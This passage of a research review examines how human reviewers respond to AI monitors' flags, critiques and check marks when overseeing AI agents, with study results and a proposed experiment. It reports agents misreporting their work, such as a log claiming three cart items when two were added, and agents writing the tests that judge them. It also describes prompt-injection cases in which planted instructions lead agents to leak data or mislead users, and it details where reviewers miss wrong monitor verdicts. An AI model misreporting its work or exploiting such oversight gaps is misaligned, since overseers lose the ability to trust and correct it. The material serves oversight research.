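In the Google DeepMind experiment, seeing the AI's reasoning and judgements made people agree with it about 15 percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, so they got no better at recognising when they should agree. The workers in the experiment by Si and colleagues did get better at this, because they started with almost no idea which claims were true and ChatGPT's explanation told them something useful. They learned more from the passages than from the explanation. People who saw both agreed with ChatGPT more often than people who saw only the passages, and were no better at telling right verdicts from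 wrong ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

A simple model suggests that the display gave raters at Google DeepMind some help in recognising the AI's correct judgements, but that they also deferred to the AI more readily, which cancelled out the benefit. If they had accepted 27% of its judgements unexamined and otherwise decided as unaided people did, they would have agreed with 55% of the wrong judgements, as they apparently did, but with only 79% of the right ones instead of 86%.

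### Invented faults and false flags

OpenAI had earlier tested AI reviewers that look only for faults. Researchers call such a model a critic and its comments critiques. A critique resembles a monitor's flag with a stated reason, and one that describes a nonexistent fault resembles a mistaken flag.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid labellers to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques written by a model and could adopt any of them with a click. Those who worked alone found faults in 54% of the model-written summaries, compared with 78% for those who saw critiques. The group with critiques also gave the summaries lower marks, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

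Saunders and colleagues recognised that the critiques could lead people to report more faults either by exposing real ones or by persuading them to see faults in good summaries. They tested this with summaries whose writers had deliberately included a misleading flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without. The writers also judged whether the other faults that labellers reported were real. About 71% of those reported with the critiques were valid, compared with 73% without.

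The critiques helped people find real problems, and a reported fault was about as likely to be valid as before. But labellers reported more faults overall, and the published averages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary. Every summary in this check contained a planted flaw, so the check couldn't show how often a critique makes people condemn a summary with nothing wrong with it, which is the mistake a reviewer makes by confirming a false flag.

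Invented faults were a more obvious problem in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model, CriticGPT, to comment on code written by ChatGPT. They pre-filled the review form with its comments for contractors who were reviewing the same code. The conditions were good for an independent check, because the contractors had typically used Python for about five years, could run the code and look things up, and spent around 50 minutes on each case.

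The contractors exercised judgement over CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted some, though they less often added their own. They wrote more complete reviews with CriticGPT's help than without it. The assisted reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own comments, but more than the reviews of contractors who worked alone. So the contractors filtered out some false flags and passed on others that they probably wouldn't have raised themselves.

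McAleese and colleagues also had their critic examine answers that one person had already rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The critic probably found many real faults that the first person had missed. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and it may include people who accepted an invented fault. In the other 76% of cases, people did not accept that the critique had found a serious problem, so they did not simply endorse every flag.

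Neither experiment had a condition in which people learned only that the critic had found a fault, and not what the fault was. A comment such as "line 40 is insecure" combines a verdict, a reason and the location of the evidence. These studies show that people pass on some of an AI reviewer's false alarms, but they don't show which part of the comment persuades people.

### Reviewers who start from a model's label

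People who prepare data for AI systems increasingly do so by accepting or correcting labels that a model suggests. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Having to supply the right figure made people correct less and accept more wrong figures, even though the table containing it was available to them.

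In agent review, overriding a flag often takes more work than confirming it. If an organisation requires a written justification for an override but lets reviewers confirm a flag with one click, it should expect them to confirm more false flags, even if the monitor gives no reason. Beck and colleagues also offered some people a bonus for accuracy, but it had no consistent effect, as in the Google DeepMind study.

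People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics found more of the errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more of them. Trust also changes as people work with a system. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to make a diagnosis, showed them an AI's suggestion and then told them the right answer. The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they had just reported high trust in it, and 8% otherwise. When they had reported low trust, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Choosing sceptical reviewers might therefore mean that fewer of an AI's errors are accepted but more of its correct answers are rejected. Neither study assigned people their level of trust, so something else about the sceptics, such as greater care, could explain part of the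 difference.

AI-suggested labels have more influence where there is no clearly right answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people sort excerpts from community conversations, many of them about health and vaccination, into themes such as "Vaccine Hesitancy". Annotators who saw a language model's suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed. They were no faster than annotators without suggestions, but most groups felt more confident and believed they understood the task better. Neither these suggestions nor the figures that Beck and colleagues used came with an argument, so people can move towards an AI's view without reading one.

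Schroeder and colleagues then used the annotators' labels to grade the model. The model scored significantly better when the annotators had seen its suggestions, because those suggestions had influenced the labels. A company that judges its monitor by how often reviewers confirm its flags would have the same problem. If a reviewer reads "leak credentials" and confirms the flag on the harmless log file, the company will count the mistaken flag as a success, and a new monitor trained on those records may learn to flag placeholder keys.

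## Experiments in which people approve or inspect agent actions

Most of the AI output in those experiments was text, code or labels. An agent's action can be harder to judge, because a command that looks harmless may be unacceptable only because of what the agent did several steps earlier. Several recent studies have asked people to approve agents' actions or inspect what an agent has done. No published study seems to have compared how people respond to a monitor's right and wrong verdicts with and without reasons. But these studies do test some things a monitor might show a reviewer, such as a summary of the facts, a request for a decision or a warning.

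### A statement of consequences without a verdict

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied agents that break a user's instructions through a series of steps that each look permissible. In their main example, an agent checks a company's supplier invoices, and the user allows it to share only the totals with an outside auditor. Because of instructions planted in a vendor's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice rows.

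The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. The plainest showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around a statement of what the action would do. For the invoices, volunteers using the ledger read that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the action would send this file to the auditor. They could open the logged events that supported the statement.

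Each volunteer decided on six acceptable and six unacceptable actions, which makes 120 decisions of each kind per screen. The gap between the two approval rates measures how well people told the actions apart:

| Screen | Unacceptable actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Gap in points | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 | 23 seconds |
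| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 | 39 seconds |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The statement may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. Volunteers who saw the statement approved 29 unacceptable actions, while those who saw the log approved 39. Adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with the statement (95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more), and the analysis was not preregistered. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the statement brought no improvement, and people approved 7 of 30 unacceptable actions with either screen.

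Like a monitor's stated reason, the statement is a short claim about what an action would do. However, Hossain and colleagues deliberately left out any verdict, so volunteers had to compare the consequence with the user's instruction themselves. A similar statement for the log upload might be "The file contains two strings in the format of access keys, and the upload would send it to the hosting firm." This is true whether or not the keys work, so the reviewer still has to find out if they do.

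The researchers also assumed that the statements were correct, so the study can't show whether people anchor on a wrong one. In real use, some would be wrong. In a separate test without human participants, the monitor behind the ledger detected 107 of 120 scripted violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. With a complete record of the agent's activity, it detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when the researchers withheld part of the record. After a miss, the reviewer could see a clear but incomplete statement directly above the approval button. Hossain and colleagues recognise that a confident, incorrect summary could produce the automation bias they hoped to prevent. They call for a study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong or incomplete.

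Half of the requests in the experiment were unacceptable, which gave people a good reason to read carefully. A user who gets one bad request in several hundred might stop opening the supporting events and rely entirely on the statement.

### When a filter decides what people see

A monitor can also influence reviewers by choosing which actions they see. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without professional software backgrounds to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, errands and travel. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

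One group of 34 people approved or denied all 18 actions. A second group of 44 people decided only on the ten actions that a language model had passed to them, while the other eight ran automatically. A third group of 35 people first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. For each, they could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

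The model escalated all seven out-of-task actions to participants, so it made no false clears. It also unnecessarily escalated three necessary actions, including the $35 airport ride that the task called for, which is a mild form of false flag. Participants saw a neutral description of each action, with no reason for flagging it and no explicit verdict. The instructions said only that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about.

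With the model filtering requests, seven of the ten that each person saw were out of task, compared with seven of 18 for people who decided on everything. People who noticed this had grounds to be stricter. Yet the group with the filter approved 46.1% of the out-of-task actions, compared with 40.3% in the group without it. Yan gives no interval for this difference. The standard error is about four points if all the decisions are treated as independent, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person made seven of these decisions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that people became more suspicious of actions just because the model had passed them on.

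The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how people handled the unnecessary escalations. The second group completed 96.9% of the necessary actions. Eight of the 11 ran automatically, so all the failures must have been among the three that the model escalated. People therefore denied about 11% of the actions escalated unnecessarily and 54% of those escalated rightly. Even without being given a reason, they could often distinguish the two, although three actions are too few to generalize about how people handle false flags.

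The people who wrote their own rules let through the most out-of-task actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to decide on 199 out-of-task actions, and they approved 133 of these (66.8%). Another 15 ran automatically under their rules, bringing the total that ran to 148.

One possible explanation is that people who had set limits in advance became less careful because they assumed that whatever still reached them had already passed a check. A reviewer might also be less careful after learning that a monitor had cleared an action. But the rules also changed which decisions people faced. Someone who had said "never" to reading private information was not asked about it later, so the people who were asked may have been more willing to agree.

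This selection can't account for the whole gap. If the participants had themselves denied all 31 out-of-task actions that their rules blocked and approved all 15 that their rules allowed, they would have approved 148 of 245, or 60%, which is still well above the other groups' rates. Uneven recruitment doesn't seem to be the cause either. Yan later added people to the rule-writing group alone, without random assignment. Among those recruited before this, the rule-writers blocked 25.0 percentage points fewer out-of-task actions than people who decided on everything (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2 points), but only 16 of the rule-writers were in this earlier sample.

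The experiment can't show whether the filter changed people's judgement, because the groups differed in several ways. The rule-writers had already thought about permissions, and they saw fewer requests than people who decided on every one. They may also have felt they were expected to say yes because they had chosen "ask". To isolate the effect of a filter, an experimenter would have to show everyone the same requests and tell a random subset of people that the requests had passed an earlier check.

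Approving an out-of-task action was not necessarily a mistake either, because participants were the assistant's users and could reasonably extend the task. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 98 of the 109 people asked agreed, perhaps because they thought the call would be useful. Someone who reviews agents for a company usually has to apply its policy, so the approval rates from this simulated day may not apply to that work.

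### Check marks based on the agent's own account

Reviewers who inspect an agent's finished work often rely on the agent's description of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. In the first of its three studies, one participant was using the agent to order a pizza online and added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

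The second study compared three kinds of summary of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a checklist of what a correct answer required. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, even though it had carried out one of the steps incorrectly.

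The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface. Each requirement had a short explanation beside it, along with a green check mark if it had been met, a yellow question mark if it was uncertain or a red cross if it had been contradicted. The interface also listed the agent's assumptions and linked them to highlighted passages in its log and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged some answers with this interface and others with the original log and screenshots. Half of the answers in each condition were wrong.

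The check marks resembled a monitor's verdict with a reason, but the researchers made them by hand from the agent's own account, without a separate monitor. If the agent wrongly described a requirement as met, the researchers gave that requirement a green check mark, so some marks were wrong. A participant who treated a mark as a second opinion was therefore counting the agent's view twice.

People made 48 judgements with each interface, and the published results imply the following counts and average confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

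| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the new interface also made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. With the original interface, they were much less sure of these than of the right answers they accepted, but with the new one this difference disappeared. Sending low-confidence cases to a second reviewer would therefore have helped to find mistakes with the original interface, but not with the new one.

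Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this false confidence because they were so visible. One participant said a check mark makes the system seem completely certain. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because the new interface introduced the marks together with the links, highlights, explanations and assumptions. The checklist in the second study also had marks, yet people recognised more wrong answers with it than with the other summaries. Isolating the effect of the marks would require testing the new interface without them.

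Participants often checked whatever was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed a mistake elsewhere. When these checks succeeded, they could raise participants' confidence even without the marks. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have limited the marks' influence on their decisions. The marks could have more influence on a reviewer with less time.

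These results come from very few people. The increase in confidence in wrongly accepted answers is based on 11 judgements with each interface, and its 95% interval barely excludes zero. The equal numbers of accepted mistakes are weak evidence that wrong check marks are harmless, because an experiment this small could miss quite a large effect.

### Warnings about a misleading agent

An agent can also mislead the person who relies on it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip, using an agent that an attacker had compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks and saw one of three kinds of warning: a disclaimer at the start, a reminder beside every response, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. The researchers asked afterwards whether people had noticed anything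 unusual.

The share of people who said they had noticed something wrong, or were unsure whether they had, was 8.6% with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. The share who could also describe what was wrong rose from 2.7% with the disclaimer to 17.2% with the alert.

The alert is the closest of the three warnings to a monitor's flag, and it was never false, because every task contained an attack. Without harmless tasks, the researchers couldn't measure how often each warning led to false suspicion, so the warnings might have helped people recognise attacks, or just made them more likely to describe anything as unusual. The rise in correct descriptions is better evidence that the alert helped, since a vaguely suspicious person would be unlikely to describe the problem correctly. The study also had no group without a warning, so it doesn't show how much any of the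 warnings helped compared with no warning.

The paper is also inconsistent about group sizes. Its description of the method gives 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables give 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the difference between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the disclaimer and the alert probably isn't.

Alerts seemed to work best where people could check the output easily. In a cover letter task, 40% of people noticed something with the alert, compared with 6.3% with the disclaimer. In the travel task, which needed more detailed checking, the alert raised the rate only from 7.9% to 15%. This fits the theory that people check when it takes little effort. But if 60 people saw the alert and each did three of the nine tasks, only about 20 people did each task with it.

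Most participants carried on without reporting anything unusual, so they didn't simply endorse the alert. Those who had missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards. Some explained that the warnings made them feel safer, as if having a safeguard meant the system was secure. Li and colleagues did not compare alerts with and without an explanation. A reason might have prompted more people to look for the problem, and if the alert was sound, even unthinking agreement would have protected them.

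*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that people can supervise an agent usefully without warnings from a separate monitor. In the study, people watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes already ticked to share personal data. Their supervision helped avoid more of the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental effort.

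### The experiment that is still missing

To test whether a monitor's reason makes reviewers endorse its verdict, an experiment would have to vary the reason for both correct and incorrect verdicts. It would also have to include both flagged and cleared actions, because a reason that makes people too ready to block an action might have a different effect when it supports allowing one.

The log upload and the deletion of "build_tmp" can serve as examples. Each would exist in two versions that differ only in the deciding fact:

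| | Flag on the log upload | Clear for deleting "build_tmp" |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict is right if | the keys work | nothing uses the folder |
| The verdict is wrong if | the keys are placeholders | a live service uses the folder |
| No reason | "Flagged" | "Cleared" |
| Reason | "Flagged: would leak credentials to a third party" | "Cleared: temporary build files" |
| Evidence only | "Flagged", with the two key-like lines highlighted | "Cleared", with the folder's name highlighted |

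The evidence-only screen keeps the monitor's verdict but replaces the monitor's argument with the material it relied on. If the screen left out the verdict too, as the Cumulative Consent Ledger does, the experimenter couldn't tell whether a difference in people's judgments came from the missing argument or the missing verdict. A fourth group would judge the same actions without any output from the monitor, to show how many mistakes people make unaided.

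If researchers write the wrong reasons themselves, these may be more or less convincing than the right ones. Paired versions prevent this common problem. A real monitor that cannot see the deciding fact would receive identical input for both versions, so the experimenter could use the same output for both. Any difference in how often reviewers confirmed that output would have to come from what they found out about the action. Hossain and colleagues used 36 matched pairs of harmful and harmless task templates to build and test their monitor, so researchers already know how to construct such material.

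The reviewers would need access to the log, the setup guide and the folder, and enough time to open them. The rest of the screen could come from existing review forms. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, has a form for human review of disputed cases. The form shows the relevant policy, the agent's actions and the state of the system before and after, along with two AI judges' labels, their confidence and a summary of why they disagree. An experimenter could keep the policy, actions and system states the same and vary only the material from the judges. For the evidence-only screen, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether monitors can find evidence that lets users verify an agent's important choices.

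The main result would be how showing the monitor's reason changes how often reviewers confirm right verdicts and how often they confirm wrong ones, compared with the screen that gives no reason. The reason helps reviewers judge only if it widens the gap between those two rates. The experimenter should calculate this separately for flags and clears.

A rise in w would show that the reason leads to more mistaken confirmations, but not that reviewers had stopped assessing the action, since some might open the setup guide and still be misled. The experimenter would therefore have to record which files reviewers opened before deciding, and ask them to explain some of their decisions afterwards. The explanations would also reveal reviewers who confirmed a sound flag for the wrong reason.

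Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most of the studies of agents so far. Suppose reviewers confirm 40% of false flags without a reason and 50% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² = 384

independent decisions on false flags for each screen. But decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If each reviewer judges four false flags and the correlation between a person's decisions is 0.2, the requirement rises by a factor of 1.6, to about 614 decisions or 154 reviewers per screen. With the unaided group, that makes 616 people. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people per screen.

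The monitor also has to be right most of the time, or reviewers will learn to ignore it. If each person judges 40 actions, including four false flags and four false clears, the monitor is right in 80% of cases. The 616 people would then make 24,640 decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 flagged transcripts a week. At that rate, they would need more than nine years. The experimenter would therefore have to recruit outside reviewers and use constructed cases, and could then repeat a smaller version with professionals. A single session would also miss the effects of time pressure and fatigue. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said both affect how closely they watch an agent.

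A monitor that is right 80% of the time would still make mistakes more often than the 0.1% of false clears in the earlier numerical model. An experimenter could show some groups fewer wrong verdicts to see whether reviewers become less careful, but would need more people to collect the same number of decisions about wrong verdicts. The paired versions also cover only mistakes caused by a missing fact. A monitor can have all the facts and still reason badly, for example by treating a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer might then be able to spot the flaw in its stated reason without opening a file, so the experiment would need a separate set of cases for these mistakes.

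## Observations of professionals and developers who work with machine alerts

People who review machine alerts for a living know their subject better than most experimental participants and are accountable for their mistakes, so they might check more carefully. But they also have a queue to clear, which might make them check less. Studies of people at work can show which effect is stronger, although researchers can seldom choose what reviewers see and often can't establish which alerts were wrong.

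### Call screeners and a faulty risk score

In one case, a software fault produced wrong scores that researchers could identify afterwards. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers either "screen in" a case, which sends a social worker to visit the family, or screen it out. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores cases from 1 to 20 by the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. When the predicted risk of removal is very high, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

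The tool sometimes calculated scores from the wrong inputs, often because a database query returned zero by mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers screened in 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families in screened-out cases, so the study can't show how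 many at-risk children the workers missed.

The workers took the tool into account at least some of the time. They screened in about 45% of all cases both before and after its introduction, but the share they screened in among cases that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%.

The mistaken label is similar to a false flag, and workers still went along with it 57% of the time, though it may not have misled them in all of those cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right inputs, so a child in a wrongly labelled case could still have needed a visit. The study also didn't measure how often workers would have screened in the same cases without the label. Overriding the label required a supervisor's approval, so some workers may have disagreed with it but decided not to ask.

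It is also unclear whether the workers noticed that the scores were wrong. A worker who relied mostly on the call and the family's records would screen in more of the underestimated cases without suspecting a fault. One result suggests that many worked this way. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the predicted risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. But if the displayed score made no difference, it is hard to explain why the overall share rose by 13 points when the tool arrived. The tool may have prompted workers to read the records more closely, or there may have been too few badly underestimated cases for a precise comparison.

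The workers had good information of their own. They had heard the call, which the tool did not use, and could open the county's records, which held the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A reviewer in a similar position would have read the log file and the hosting firm's setup guide before seeing the flag on the upload.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that reasons could have helped or harmed. If the tool had listed its inputs, workers might have seen that some were wrong and discovered the fault. They might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The study shows that experienced people can resist a wrong verdict, but not whether they would have resisted one that came with a plausible argument. The fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiment, who did read such arguments, did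 worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. The missing reasons could explain the difference, but so could the workers' training, their extra information or the seriousness of the decision.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Two studies of professional fraud analysts varied whether the analysts saw an explanation. At a large online retailer, a model scores each payment for fraud risk. The system accepts payments with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends most of the uncertain ones in between to analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three analysts to judge past payments from this uncertain group. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same three analysts and different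 payments.

In both studies, the analysts first saw only the payment details, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation of the score. The explanation listed the six details that had influenced the score most, in red if they raised the risk and in green if they lowered it. Each study tried three methods of producing these lists. The second also tested lists of randomly chosen details and lists of irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

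In the first study, half of the payments were fraudulent. In the second, 15% were, as in the retailer's real caseload:

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, half fraud | Average time | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Average time | Frauds caught, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s | 49% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s | 49% |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 58–67 s | 38–41% |
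| Details, score and random explanation | not tested | not tested | 83% | 56 s | 39% |
| Details, score and irrelevant explanation | not tested | not tested | 81% | 62 s | 30% |

The first study seems to show that analysts who saw the score worked faster but were barely more accurate than chance, and that explanations restored some of the lost accuracy. That improvement was not statistically significant, however, and Amarasinghe and colleagues objected to the study's design. Analysts who expect fraud to be rare may judge badly when half the payments are fraudulent. Accuracy also treats all payments and all mistakes as equally important, although the retailer loses more from a missed fraud than from a blocked customer. Finally, the analysts had to accept or reject each payment, whereas at work they can pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. Four researchers worked on both studies, so these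 objections are partly a team's revision of its own work.

With these changes, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and the explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions. The main measure, the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through the analysts' mistakes, was 8.9% with the score alone and 9.7% to 11.6% with the explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

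The accuracy figures from the second study need careful reading because only 15% of the payments were fraudulent. Approving every payment without looking would be correct about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. The analysts were more accurate with the score partly because they rejected fewer payments (17% instead of 22%), but they caught no more of the frauds.

The last column of the table is more worrying, because the analysts caught about ten percentage points fewer frauds once they had explanations. But each condition included only about 75 frauds, and the differences between individual explanation methods and the score alone were not significant. The explanations always came last, and the analysts got no feedback along the way, so they may have grown more lenient over time for other reasons. The order could also have affected the earlier comparison between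 the payment details and the score.

Real explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 12% of their decisions with only the payment details, 24% with the score and 27–36% with a real explanation. With the random and irrelevant lists, which they recognised as poor information, they were about as confident as with the score alone. Their decisions were still about as good as with the real lists. In Lai and Tan's experiment, by contrast, randomly highlighted words made inexperienced people follow the AI more often. Fraud analysts may be less swayed by an empty reason, but neither fraud study measured how often they followed a right or a wrong verdict. Most of the payments also had mid-range scores, which barely indicate a verdict either way.

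Interviews after the second study showed that the three analysts used the explanations differently. One stopped reading them if they didn't make sense. Another checked them against the payment details, though the researchers suspect that these checks took more time than an analyst would spend at work. One analyst also found the experiment much less stressful than the real job because there were fewer payments to review. Even a study with real analysts and payments can therefore miss the effect of workload, and a busy analyst might either skip the explanation or rely on it completely. The analysts said it would help to know how accurate the explanations had been for earlier payments, which would also help them decide when a check is worthwhile.

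### Security analysts and the alerts they never see

Security analysts' work is closer to reviewing an agent, since they often have to decide whether a command on a company's computers is an attack. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Singh and others studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at one organisation sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest group of queries (31%) was about understanding, analysing or writing commands, and another 22% were about writing and editing text. The analysts used the model to understand what they saw rather than to make important decisions for them.

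Explaining a command can be hard to separate from judging it. An analyst who asks what a deletion command does and reads that it "removes temporary build files" now has a reason to close the alert, even though the model gave no verdict. The query log records the question and the answer, but not whether the analyst looked inside the folder. The survey likewise warns that figures on use don't measure the quality of an investigation.

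*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study with 18 analysts and 50 real security incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors, while summaries that analysts wrote with the model's help could be clearer and take less effort. An analyst can notice an error in a summary by checking it against the record, but nothing in the summary prompts them to look for a detail it leaves out.

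Many alerts may never reach an analyst. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) proposes an agent that closes alerts it classifies as harmless and leaves the rest for people. The paper tests the agent on 600 alerts from a large company, 150 of each of four types. For three types, the agent sent people every alert that the company's analysts had escalated, but for the fourth it sent only 81% of them. In use, the company would check a sample of the closed alerts for threats the agent had missed.

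These results depend on the analysts' earlier decisions, which Chen and colleagues treated as correct. If an analyst had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the evaluation would count the agent as right for closing the same alert. Once the agent was in use, analysts would also decide fewer of the alerts it tends to close, so their record would become less informative. A company could then have excellent figures on how its analysts handle alerts but know very little about the alerts the agent wrongly closed.

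### Developers who oversee agents

Most developers who use agents review the agent's own account of its work rather than a separate monitor's verdict. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, possibly because they gave it small tasks it finished quickly. They preferred to agree on a plan first and review the result afterwards.

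Many developers then treated the agent's plan as a reliable record of what it had done. One developer read the plan and the final result but said of the agent's other steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though the agent sometimes wrote the tests. Others made spot checks, such as glancing over the names and inputs of new functions and comparing the changes with the agent's summary.

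A plan can mislead a reviewer in the same way as a monitor's reason. "Delete temporary build files" is a sensible step in a plan for freeing disk space, and a developer can approve it without finding out that the "build_tmp" folder now holds live data. Comparing the agent's actions with the plan won't reveal the mistake, because deleting the folder follows the plan.

Developers were most inclined to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking it looked right, but probably couldn't have recognised a subtle error. Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed. As the earlier calculation with two monitors showed, agreement is weak evidence if both systems tend to make the same mistakes.

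Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on the developer's understanding of the code. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is consistent with the argument by Vasconcelos and colleagues that people check more when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more material than anyone can read, rather than as laziness, but they didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

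*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of others, 107 of whom answered questions about agents' permission requests. Of these 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. They reported taking more care with riskier actions, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 34% said they had become less careful over time.

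In the same survey, 42% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Reviewers can't be persuaded by an explanation they don't read, so experiments in which participants have little else to do may exaggerate the influence of long explanations. Their results may apply better to short ones, such as "temporary build files", which a busy reviewer can read at a glance.

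These accounts are self-reported, and there are signs that they are too flattering. In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the people interviewed described partial understanding or none. The paper also cites an eye-tracking study that found developers reviewed code labelled as AI-written differently from how they said they did.

Interviews also cannot separate the effect of a reason from the effect of workload. One practitioner said that with three hours left to deliver something, they would read nothing and just test the result. A developer who approves deleting "build_tmp" in that situation might have found the reason convincing, or might have approved it even without one. To find out, researchers would have to remove the reason while keeping the deadline.

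### What an override rate can and cannot show

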